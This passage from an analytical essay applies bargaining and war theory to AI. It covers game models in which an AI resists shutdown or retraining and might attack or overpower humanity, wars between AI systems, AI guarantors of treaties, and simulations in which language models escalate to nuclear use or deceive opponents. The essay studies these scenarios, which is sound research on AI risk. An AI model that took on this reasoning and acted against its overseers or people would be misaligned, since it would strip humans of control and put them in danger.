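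Some of the things humans and AI would most want to bargain over would also change who is stronger. The AI would have little left to bargain with if it accepted a reliable off-switch, and humans would soon have little left if they let it improve itself freely. Goldstein compares such concessions to the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. A partial right to self-improvement would still shift power, but by less.

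Goldstein also worries about how destructive the war would be. Human enemies often limit a war without a formal agreement, for example by stopping at a river or not using poison gas. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious stopping places focal points. Goldstein models the choice as a game in which both sides get 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

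Humans and AI would have few focal points for limiting a war between them. Each side in a human war has civilians it wants to protect, so each has a reason to spare the other's. An AI might have no civilians or territory of its own, and its data centres might be inside human cities. If neither side could find a point at which to stop, the war would probably be extremely destructive, which is a reason to doubt that cheap AI weapons would keep total losses low.

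To address these problems, Goldstein recommends better tests of military abilities, more research into how AI systems work, war games and limits on how fast AI improves. To create focal points, he suggests giving AI a physical territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a group of AI computers. He also suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic government.

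Some of these measures would work against each other. Giving AI a territory could help both sides limit a war, but it would also give AI a base for growing stronger. Goldstein suggests designing AI to think more like people, to reduce misunderstandings, and also building many kinds that think differently from one another, to make it hard for them to unite against humans. Developers could do some of both, but systems that all reason like people might also understand one another better, and so find it easier to unite.

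### A game in which both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law adds to the danger of conflict. A company that owns an AI is entitled to everything the AI produces. If the AI's goals match the company's by 40%, the company would do better to replace it with one whose goals match by 80%. An AI that could foresee this would have a reason to resist. If it did, the police, courts and perhaps the army would help the company. The company would get most of the benefit of shutting the AI down, but everyone else would share the risk that the AI fought back.

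The model has two players, AI and humans. Each can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An AI attack includes anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. Salib and Goldstein chose the following payoffs, and say that only their order matters for the basic result.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
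|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. Attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of nothing if it attacks. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both were peaceful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI does not help, because it already expects people to shut it down.

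The law has blocked a settlement in this case, but the war is still inefficient, because it leaves the two sides with 2,000 in total when peace would have left them with 6,000. The law helps cause the war by giving neither side a way to make a believable promise, not by reducing what peace would be worth to them.

The result also depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the conflict might instead resemble a game of chicken, in which mutual attack is so bad that each side prefers to give way if it expects the other to attack. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

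*From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay about the article, objects that reducing the situation to one humanity, one AI and two possible moves greatly simplifies it. Many AI systems might have different goals, and some might side with people. Salib and Goldstein anticipate this objection, replying that copies of one AI with identical goals might act as a single player. Goldstein's other paper adds that AI systems could learn to act together through strikes or pooled money, and that even poorly coordinated systems could fight something like a guerrilla war. Treating humans as a single player is less plausible, since companies and governments would disagree about whether to attack and might try to use the AI against one another.

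### Why a right not to be deleted may not help

An obvious reform would be to protect AI systems from deletion, as animal cruelty laws protect animals from the worst treatment. The company could still make the AI work almost entirely for the company's ends. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys under these conditions gets a payoff of 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from mutual war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so there is peace.

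This peace keeps humans safe only while they exploit the AI. If they left it alone, the AI could get 5,000 by attacking them. *Beyond Control*, another essay on the article, calls the arrangement "incredibly fragile", and a small change to the payoffs can end it. Suppose that attacking a peaceful opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, because the attack destroys more. Humans who exploit a defenceless AI then have at most 3,999 to share with it. If they give it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting, they keep less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone, so no level of protection satisfies both sides.

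Humans might also break the promise. Every improvement in the AI's treatment takes something from its owner, so the AI would expect people to withdraw the protection when it became inconvenient. The promise would be least believable if people thought the AI was becoming more powerful and wanted to act first.

### Contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who wrong them, as corporations already can. To explain why, they start with a sale in which the seller values the goods at 1 and the buyer values them at 6. Both gain at a price of 3, but the buyer would gain more by taking the goods without paying, and the seller by taking the money without delivering. If both expect this, they do not trade. A court that makes them keep their promises lets them trade.

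A contract in which humans and AI promise not to fight would not work, because if one side destroyed the other, the destroyed side could not sue. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on a very large number of small trades, each of which a court could enforce. For instance, people might trade computing power for a cure for a cancer. Both sides would then lose all future trade by going to war. The AI would also need property rights to keep what it earned. These would give it something to lose, so courts could punish it for fraud or violence, which they could not do if it already expected to be deleted.

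A simplified version of their argument shows how much trade this requires. Suppose future trade adds T to what each side gets from peace. Peace is then worth 3,000 + T to each side, and attacking a peaceful opponent is still worth 5,000, so neither side gains by attacking if T is more than 2,000. At a discount rate of 5%, trade that gave each side 100 a year forever would be worth 2,000 to each.

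Trade makes peace possible in this version, but does not guarantee it. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking too, because it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. Staying peaceful is the better choice if a side thinks the chance of an attack is below 50% when T is 3,000, or below about 91% when T is 12,000. Salib and Goldstein argue that even if the law could not strictly control either side, it would still matter as a focal point, because each side could expect the other to follow it.

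Letting AI systems own property and make contracts might look easy compared with a peace process in Karabakh or Ukraine. Contract law already exists, and it already covers corporations, which are not human. The main drawback would be the risk that an AI might use its income to make itself harder to control. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade would usually give the AI more reason to keep the peace, but they say these rights are no panacea. They think political rights are probably unnecessary, although Goldstein's paper on war suggests that taking part in democratic government could help keep AI peaceful.

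### What happens if human work loses its value

Conquest is unattractive today largely because a country's wealth depends on its people, who are hard to control. The United States could probably defeat Mexico, but it would struggle to make Mexicans work as productively under occupation as they do now, and it would lose a valuable trading partner. Some people in online debates argue that AI would change this. If machines did nearly all the work, people would live mainly on income from property, which an invader can take more easily than willing work.

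Suppose a country produces 100 a year, 70 from its workers and 30 from its land and machines. An invader that seized the land and machines and spent 25 a year on the occupation would gain 5, less than the 10 it might gain from trade. If AI raised the share from land and machines to 95, the same occupation would gain the invader 70. This reasoning applies both to a state that uses AI and to an AI acting for itself.

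The argument's weak point is its assumption that the property survives the fighting. A defender could wreck its own factories and data centres before losing them, and the threat to do so might deter an attack. Still, the worry has precedents. Landlords lived off their property without producing much themselves, and many lost it after communist takeovers.

Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful trading partners for longer than most observers think, even if AI becomes better at every task, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can use an hour of computing time either to do research worth $100 or to maintain ten servers, and a person can maintain one server in an hour. The AI gives up $10 of research for each server it maintains itself, so it gains by paying a person anything less than $10 to do it.

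But if the AI can build a robot that maintains a server for 0.1, a person can't charge more than 0.1 for the same work, and that may not buy an hour's worth of food. Comparative advantage can leave some trade that benefits both sides, but that trade may not be valuable enough to prevent a war or support a human population.

How long trade stays useful also matters. Suppose it brings each side 150 a year, but for only ten years. At a 5% discount rate, that is worth about 1,160 to each side today, well short of the 2,000 needed for peace. Trade would have to last about 23 years to reach 2,000. If both sides could foresee the end of trade, either might attack before then.

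### When one side expects an easy win

Salib and Goldstein assume that even a successful attack causes substantial losses. Suppose instead that the AI expects to defeat unprepared humans with almost no damage, and so to gain 5,900 of the 6,000 that the two sides together have in peacetime.

| What the AI expects from attacking peaceful humans | Trade gain that makes peace worth more to the AI |
|---|---|
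| 3,999 (a destructive attack) | about 50 a year |
| 5,000 (Salib and Goldstein's figure) | 100 a year |
| 5,900 (an easy win) | 145 a year |

The AI needs only about 50% more from trade than before to stay peaceful. An easy win would be more dangerous if the AI could also do without people, because it would then have almost nothing to gain from trade. Salib and Goldstein accept that AI strong enough to reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from us and have nothing to fear from a war. Goldstein compares this to people stepping on anthills, where bargaining models no longer apply.

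A settlement would still be possible in principle, but it might be very bad for humans. Without gains from trade, the AI would accept no less than 5,900 rather than fight a war it would easily win, leaving humans less than 2% of the total. For comparison, housing everyone on Earth as densely as in Bangladesh would take about 4% of the world's land, not counting farms. A share of wealth is not the same as a share of land, and a tiny share of a much larger economy might support everyone comfortably. But the AI would probably value land and energy most in the early years, when it needed them to grow and people could least do without them.

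Humans could ask for more in a settlement if they could make a war more damaging to the AI, for instance with a device that automatically destroyed computers after an attack. They would need to convince the AI that the device worked, and the AI might then find a way to disable it. A settlement that was bad for humans would also weaken them in later negotiations, so the AI might soon demand better terms for itself.

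Of these cases, an easy win by AI comes closest to meeting the formal condition for an efficient war. Fighting would waste only 100, so if guards, inspectors and courts would cost more than 100 over the full length of a peace, war would leave more in total. War might also end the dispute for good, because a permanently powerless humanity could not reopen it. A human victory would be less final, since a company could build another AI with similar goals, and governments would have to spend money to prevent that.

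This calculation treats everything humans lose as a gain for the AI. If the AI has no experiences and nothing can go well or badly for it, those gains may have no value to anyone. The loss from the war is then at least the 3,000 that humans would have had at peace, and no plausible amount of guarding would make the war efficient. If the AI's interests do matter, its gains and losses count too, but the total still wouldn't show that one side had lost everything. Salib and Goldstein leave aside whether AI is conscious because they want to predict behaviour, but judging whether the war was efficient requires considering that question.

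### Wars between AI systems

AI systems might also fight one another, with humans as bystanders. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, consider two ways this could happen. AI systems might end up in a conflict that all of them would have preferred to avoid, or they might fight because the harm would fall on humans and not on them.

Even very capable AI systems could still fight, because they could face the same information and commitment problems that lead states to war. Early in a race, each side might also avoid tools that could solve these problems, for fear that the other would exploit the tools.

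The second possibility is more important for the argument about efficient war. Suppose two AI systems fight over 100 units of computing power and lose 2 units between them, but destroy cities that neither values. If reaching and keeping an agreement would have used up 3 units, the war is efficient for the two systems but a catastrophe for everyone else. People would be like a neighbouring country whose losses neither side counts, except that they might have no army that either side needed to take seriously.

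An AI might also have preferences that make it want to fight. Fearon's result requires that neither side likes risk for its own sake. Suppose two equally strong systems dispute a prize of 100 units, and each values a share at the square of its size. Each then finds a 50% chance of the whole prize as good as about 71 units for certain. They cannot both get 71, so no fixed division satisfies both. They could still avoid war by drawing lots, if each could trust the other to accept the result.

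Drawing lots would not satisfy two systems that wanted to hurt each other. If a war takes 10 units from each, and each values a unit of its rival's loss as much as 1.2 units of its own gain, both count the war as a net gain of 2 units. They would rather fight even if they could keep the peace without using any resources. Developers might reduce this danger by not rewarding an AI during training for making its rivals worse off, as a contest with only one winner can do.

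## AI systems as negotiators, advisers and guarantors

The argument that AI could make war efficient depends on AI making fighting much cheaper without doing the same for settling. But much of the work of making peace involves information, such as estimating who would win a war, looking for terms that suit both sides and checking that each side keeps its promises. Software that can plan a military campaign might help with these tasks too. If AI reduced the costs of fighting, of settling before a war and of settling after one by the same proportion, it would not make any previously wasteful war efficient.

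Some writers on AI risk expect forecasting systems to make international institutions cheaper. If they did, war would become more expensive relative to peace, even if its own cost stayed the same. How much this would help depends on which part of a settlement is expensive. In the opening example, a settlement used up 6 out of a prize of 100, and AI cut the cost of fighting from 20 to 4. The table below splits that 6 into invented amounts, assuming that armed rivals spend more on weapons than on diplomats.

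| Part of the settlement cost | Before AI | AI drafts and monitors | Better monitoring also lets both sides cut arms by a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiating | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ratifying | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Monitoring | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Arms that protect the peace | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 4.65 | 3.65 |

A war that leaves nothing to settle wastes 4. Peace wastes more than that if AI only drafts and monitors the agreement, and would still waste 4.5 if drafting and monitoring used no resources. Peace wastes less than the war if the two sides can also cut their arms. In this example, AI prevents an efficient war only if the rivals trust the monitoring enough to give up some weapons.

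### Estimating who would win

States may fight because each has private information about its own strength. A forecasting system that combined satellite images, budgets and records of past battles could bring their estimates of relative strength closer. One forum contributor expected this to make wars between a great power and a small one less likely, but to have little effect on wars between two great powers.

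A state can respond to better forecasts by making its military strength harder to predict. In 2008 the political scientists Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori published a model in which states that start with no military secrets choose to create some, for instance by arming unpredictably and hiding what they have bought. A rival that knew exactly how many missiles a country had could offer it just enough to prevent a war. If the rival is unsure and the arsenal might be large, the country can hope for a better offer, even though the uncertainty sometimes leads to fighting. If AI made existing weapons easier to count, governments might spend more on decoys and secret programmes.

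A state can also lose some military advantages by revealing them. Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 100, that a war would cost each of them 10, and that A believes it has an 80% chance of winning. B has found a flaw in A's radar software that reduces A's real chance to 50%. A insists on at least the 70 it expects from a war, which leaves B at most 30, but B expects 40 from fighting. If A knew about the flaw and could not repair it, both would accept any division that gave A between 40 and 60. But B can't prove that the flaw exists without describing it, and A would then repair it and could demand up to 90.

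People on online forums have discussed using a trusted third party, possibly an AI system, to arbitrate such cases. Each side would tell it everything, and it would announce terms without explaining them. But if it awarded A only 50, A would realise that B was hiding something and start looking for it. So the two sides would have to bind themselves to the terms before hearing them.

A might not agree to immediate arbitration. If it thinks there is an even chance that B has found a flaw, it expects an average of 65 from arbitration now (50 with a flaw, 80 without). If it first spends 3 on finding and repairing any flaw, it can then go to arbitration and keep 77. But if B has found a flaw, B has a reason to attack before A finishes. If A expects such an attack, searching first is worth only 57 on average, so A does better to accept arbitration at once. The scheme therefore works if A has no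 time to search safely, but governments rarely agree to binding arbitration so quickly.

New weapons raise a similar difficulty. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, a government would have struggled to convince a rival with calculations alone that an atomic bomb would work, and the calculations might have helped the rival build one.

### Satellites and surprise attacks

Reconnaissance satellites provide a historical test of whether better information prevents wars. In *Spying from Space* (2021), the political scientists Early and Gartzke studied pairs of states between 1950 and 2010. They found that military disputes with high casualties were significantly less likely when either state had such satellites, and especially when both did. In an article for the Lowy Institute, they add that the finding holds after they account for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

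"Significantly" means that the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, but it does not measure how many wars the satellites prevented. Few governments owned reconnaissance satellites in these years, and the first two, the United States and the Soviet Union, also had large nuclear arsenals that discouraged attack. Statistical controls may not account for every such difference.

Early and Gartzke think satellites work mainly by preventing surprise. A country planning a large attack has to gather troops and vehicles, and it knows others can see them. A country that can watch its neighbours also has less reason to strike first out of fear.

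Another possible explanation for war, which bears directly on AI, is that some military advantages are lost once the enemy knows about them. A government whose spy finds a weakness in an enemy's defences can use it in an attack but not in negotiations, because the enemy would repair it. Satellites keep working when everybody knows about them, so the advantage they give can lead to concessions instead of war.

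By this reasoning, AI that counts tanks in satellite images should help keep the peace, since a government can show the images to its rival. AI that finds flaws in the rival's computer networks may have the opposite effect. It would also improve a government's forecast of a war, but the two sides could not safely discuss what it found.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 showed how little satellites can reveal about intentions. The month before, as Russian troops gathered near the border, Early and Gartzke wrote in Good Authority that Russia could no longer surprise Ukraine with a large invasion, and that the size of the force it would need might make President Putin hesitate. They also warned that satellites show what a state is doing but not why.

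Early and Gartzke wrote in 360info later that year that Putin had not tried to hide the build-up and had used it to make demands of NATO, so many observers thought he was bluffing. American and British officials predicted some of the attacks accurately enough that Russian commanders had to change their plans. Early and Gartzke compared satellites to security cameras, which deter some criminals but not all. Photographs could not show how long Ukraine's soldiers would resist. The invasion shows that both sides can see the same army and still expect different results from using it, though one case does not refute a tendency across sixty years.

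Satellites did help Ukraine once the war had begun. Western governments shared images and intelligence that helped Ukrainian units find Russian columns, and commercial images contradicted Russian denials of war crimes in Bucha. Satellites that make a treaty easier to monitor can therefore also make an army more effective, so they do not necessarily favour peace.

### Finding terms and getting them accepted

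Once two sides have some idea of how a war would end, they need terms that both prefer to fighting. AI could search many more combinations of payments, territory and trade than a team of diplomats, and estimate who would gain or lose from each. It could also help governments write agreements whose terms change with circumstances, such as a share of canal fees that rises when traffic falls. Countries could admit a distrusted partner to an agreement on poor terms, then improve those terms as it complied.

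Frequent revision might reduce the commitment problem that leads to preventive war, because power would shift less between one bargain and the next. Take a prize of 100 and a war that would cost each side 10, so that the surplus is 20. If a rising state's prospects in a war improve by 6 points a year and the two sides revise their agreement every year, the declining side never loses more than 6 between revisions, and the rising side can compensate it. If they revise the agreement every five years, the loss is 30 and the declining side may attack. (This ignores the discounting of future benefits.)

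Slow ratification is therefore more dangerous than its direct expense suggests. An AI system might draft a revision overnight, but if parliaments take five years to approve it, the two sides still bargain only every five years. AI could also speed up the shift in power, and if it raised the yearly shift from 6 points to 25, even annual revisions would come too late.

Politics may be harder to speed up than drafting. In the Nagorno-Karabakh talks, fear of the reaction at home did more to prevent a deal than slow drafting did. Forecasts of public reaction might help a leader choose a deal that voters would accept. If both governments could see that voters on each side firmly supported an agreement, they might also trust each other more to keep it.

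These benefits depend on people believing the forecasts. During the coronavirus pandemic, the models that governments used to choose policies became politically disputed. Rival states might build their own forecasting systems and reject each other's results, especially if nobody could explain how a system had reached them. Politicians could also use AI to make a settlement look like treason or a war look easy. Much depends on who controls the data and whether ordinary citizens can use the same tools as their leaders. International officials have little personal reason to replace the institutions that employ them, so cheaper methods might exist for years before anyone adopts them.

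### An AI system as guarantor

One proposal from online debates would have AI systems enforce agreements between great powers. No authority does this now, because no great power would trust another state, or an institution run by its rivals, with enough weapons to control it.

Supporters of the proposal think that an AI system might eventually be a more acceptable guarantor than a human government. Engineers might be able to make it follow fixed rules indefinitely, whereas nobody can guarantee that a human government would. Each state could give it secret information, which it would use to check compliance but not share. If it also controlled enough weapons to punish a violation, the two states could disarm and save the largest part of the settlement cost. The American states set a partial precedent when they handed military power to a federal government, as did members of the European Union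 when they gave up some of their sovereignty to secure cooperation.

The main technical difficulty is ensuring that each side knows what it is agreeing to. Engineers cannot tell how an AI system will behave just by inspecting its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. If two states trained a system together, one might secretly sabotage it, and any tool for detecting sabotage would also need checking. According to the proposal, advanced AI systems could inspect one another's weights, help to train the guarantor and share custody of it, and the two states would not need complete certainty.

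The second part of this answer is sound if a betrayed state would lose only the disputed prize. A state that expects 50 from a war, 60 from a guaranteed peace and nothing if the guarantor betrays it should accept the peace if it thinks the chance of betrayal is below one in six. But a government that disarms may lose its independence as well as the prize, so it would insist on a much lower risk.

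Leaders would also have to be willing to hand over their weapons. Supporters expect this to become easier as armed forces automate, because leaders will already depend on AI systems and will listen when those systems recommend a deal. But this does not seem to follow, because a general who relies on software that his own country built and can switch off need not trust software that gives an enemy a share of control. Confidence in a national system might even make a leader less willing to accept a joint one, especially if the national system predicts victory.

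A country about to gain a decisive lead has little reason to accept a guarantor that would limit it, though its rivals would have strong reasons to negotiate or threaten before it succeeded. Critics of the proposal have asked whether AI will improve cooperation before it lets one country win outright, and nobody has a good answer yet. Countries might start with small agreements and expand them as confidence grew, but this could be too slow.

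A successful guarantor could also make a bad settlement permanent. The settlement could waste very little and still be unjust, because its terms would reflect who was powerful when the parties made it. Leaders whose AI systems were loyal to them personally might also use it to exclude their own citizens.

If a guarantor of this kind worked, there would be little reason to settle disputes by war, even an efficient one, just as there was little reason to use trial by battle once the English royal courts offered a jury.

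### Why AI may suit peace better than war

Lindsay offers a reason to expect AI to make settling disputes easier before it makes fighting easier. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, he writes that most of AI's impressive uses have come from commerce, where companies have plentiful data, many chances to practise and laws that others mostly obey. Wars are confusing, rare and largely lawless, so commercial success may be a poor guide to how AI will perform in them.

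He also questions the idea that machines will simply replace soldiers and staff officers. When cars replaced horses, people had to build roads, repair shops and petrol stations. Armed forces that adopt AI will similarly need new organisations to support it, and their administration may become too complex for anyone to manage. If so, AI would reduce the cost of war by less than comparing a soldier's wages with a robot's price suggests.

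Lindsay's main historical example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American research programme of the 1980s that aimed to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from one of its advisory panels because he thought nobody could make the software reliable. Its programmers would have to guess what enemy missiles and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions beforehand. In earlier wars, programmers had corrected military software in the field, but they would have no time to do so in a missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes.

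Parnas's objections apply much less to peacetime monitoring. Software that checks a demilitarised zone every day produces a steady supply of images, and inspectors can visit the zone to correct its mistakes. Customs records and ship movements offer similar opportunities. For this kind of monitoring, Lindsay's argument is a good reason to doubt that settlement will stay difficult while war becomes easier.

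The argument is less convincing for the other parts of a settlement. Peace talks between enemies are also rare and secretive, and have no reliable legal authority behind them. AI trained on millions of commercial contracts might be little better prepared for talks over Donbas than for a battle there. Long wars can also produce the data that Lindsay thinks armies lack, such as the Ukrainian battlefield data that Britain plans to use.

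Lindsay does not expect AI to bring general peace. The networks and institutions that make it productive also give states more opportunities for espionage, sabotage and political manipulation. These conflicts tend to be long and ambiguous, whereas supporters of military AI hope for quick and decisive victories. They may take few resources to start, but if they don't resolve the dispute, the states involved bear the losses from them in addition to any from a later settlement.

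### Advice on whether to fight

AI could also influence a government's decision to fight before diplomats have had time to find a settlement. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes two ways this could happen. A state might begin a war that no leader had chosen by letting an automated defence system respond to a cyberattack, or by letting autonomous vehicles respond to one another at sea or in the air. Or leaders might make the decision themselves but rely on an AI system's predictions and recommendations.

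Erskine and Miller think AI will inevitably be used more directly in decisions about going to war, and soon. It already contributes indirectly, because intelligence agencies use it to collect and analyse information. In late 2024, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI made their models available for American defence and security work through agreements with defence contractors or other technology companies. These agreements covered a wide range of military tasks, so they are only indirect evidence that governments will ask AI whether to go to war, but they give officials access to tools they could use for this.

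The two scholars worry most about automation bias, people's tendency to trust and follow a computer's output. They argue that language models only imitate reasoning and have no concern for truth, so officials who treat them as wise advisers will defer to them too much. Others would dispute this account of language models, but the danger exists either way, because officials may defer even more to a system that usually reasons well, which would leave them less prepared for its mistakes.

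Warnings of rare events are easy to misread. Suppose that on any given day of a crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a rival is about to attack. A warning system detects 99% of real preparations and raises a false alarm on 1% of other days. When the alarm sounds, the chance of an attack is still only about 9%, because false alarms far outnumber correct warnings. A leader who took "99% accurate" to mean that an attack was almost certain might strike first and start an unnecessary war.

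Better advice could prevent some wars, but leaders who have already decided to fight can ignore it, as American officials did before invading Iraq. An AI adviser might make unwelcome advice easier to ignore, because staff could keep changing the assumptions until the AI gave the answer their leader wanted.

### Language models in negotiations and simulated crises

Most experiments on how AI would negotiate use games. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reviews several. In Diplomacy, a board game in which players form and betray alliances, Bakhtin and colleagues found in 2022 that AI could negotiate impressively but had a troubling tendency to deceive. Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros later recorded nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when it hurt them badly, and Anthropic's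 Claude adapted to its opponent. A government's choice of model could therefore affect whether it reached a deal and on what terms.

Earlier crisis simulations gave reason for concern. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues reported that several language models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. That year, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and were highly sensitive to how the researchers described the situation.

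In his 2026 study, Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as leaders of rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, six for each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself. The scenarios included disputes over alliances, scarce resources and the survival of a government. Twelve of the games had a stated deadline.

In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted what the other would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

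Across roughly 650 choices, no model chose any of the eight options that ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they took was a return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. When they de-escalated, they reduced the violence without conceding anything to the opponent. The following table gives the share of each model's games in which it crossed each of three nuclear thresholds.

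| Model | Use of tactical nuclear weapons or higher | Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne says that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, but that figure may be too high. His scale ranks a threat of strategic attack above limited nuclear use, so a model that jumped straight to the threat seems to count as having used tactical weapons even if it fired nothing. Both all-out wars attributed to GPT-5.2 came from the accident rule, which raised an already extreme choice to the maximum. Gemini deliberately chose all-out war once.

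After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. When little was at stake, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once it moved to nuclear options it often went further than it had said it would. This helped it win games, but a diplomat whose promises become less reliable as the stakes rise is poorly suited to negotiating a peace treaty.

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four against the other models. With a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold every time and won six of eight games. Mediators in real talks often set deadlines to force a decision, and Payne's results suggest that anyone relying on an AI adviser should first test it under time pressure. However, the deadlines appeared only in certain scenarios, so he could not fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' stories.

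Payne suggests two reasons why the models never conceded. Training may make some forms of escalation easier to learn than giving in, or the models may have reasoned that any concession would ruin their reputation. The game's design may also have discouraged concessions, because each side had to concede alone, with no guarantee of anything in return, and every game ended with a winner. In the bargaining model, a state gives something up in exchange for peace. Models that refuse to concede for nothing might still accept a treaty that bound both sides.

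The instructions also encouraged boldness. In some scenarios, the model was told that its opportunity might not come again, and Payne found reasoning about preventive action in every game about shifts in power. The models could therefore follow the logic of preventive war, but this is weaker evidence of how often they would recommend one without that prompt. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a scenario about an alliance, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, although one was slowly losing territory. When Claude played Gemini in the same scenario, the game escalated quickly and ended after 16 turns.

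Twenty-one games between fictional countries cannot show how often AI advice would cause a real war. No leaders or voters were at risk, and no human adviser could object. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and he sees the games partly as a way to learn where the models' reasoning differs from people's.

His games are also a poor test of whether AI would make settlements easier to reach, because the models had no mediator, monitoring system or enforceable treaty. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) is closer to the question because it covers arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation. A more direct experiment would give each side private information about its own strength, let the two sides make binding payments to each other, and compare how often human negotiators reached a deal with and without AI help. It could also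 measure how long each deal took and how much each side lost when talks failed.
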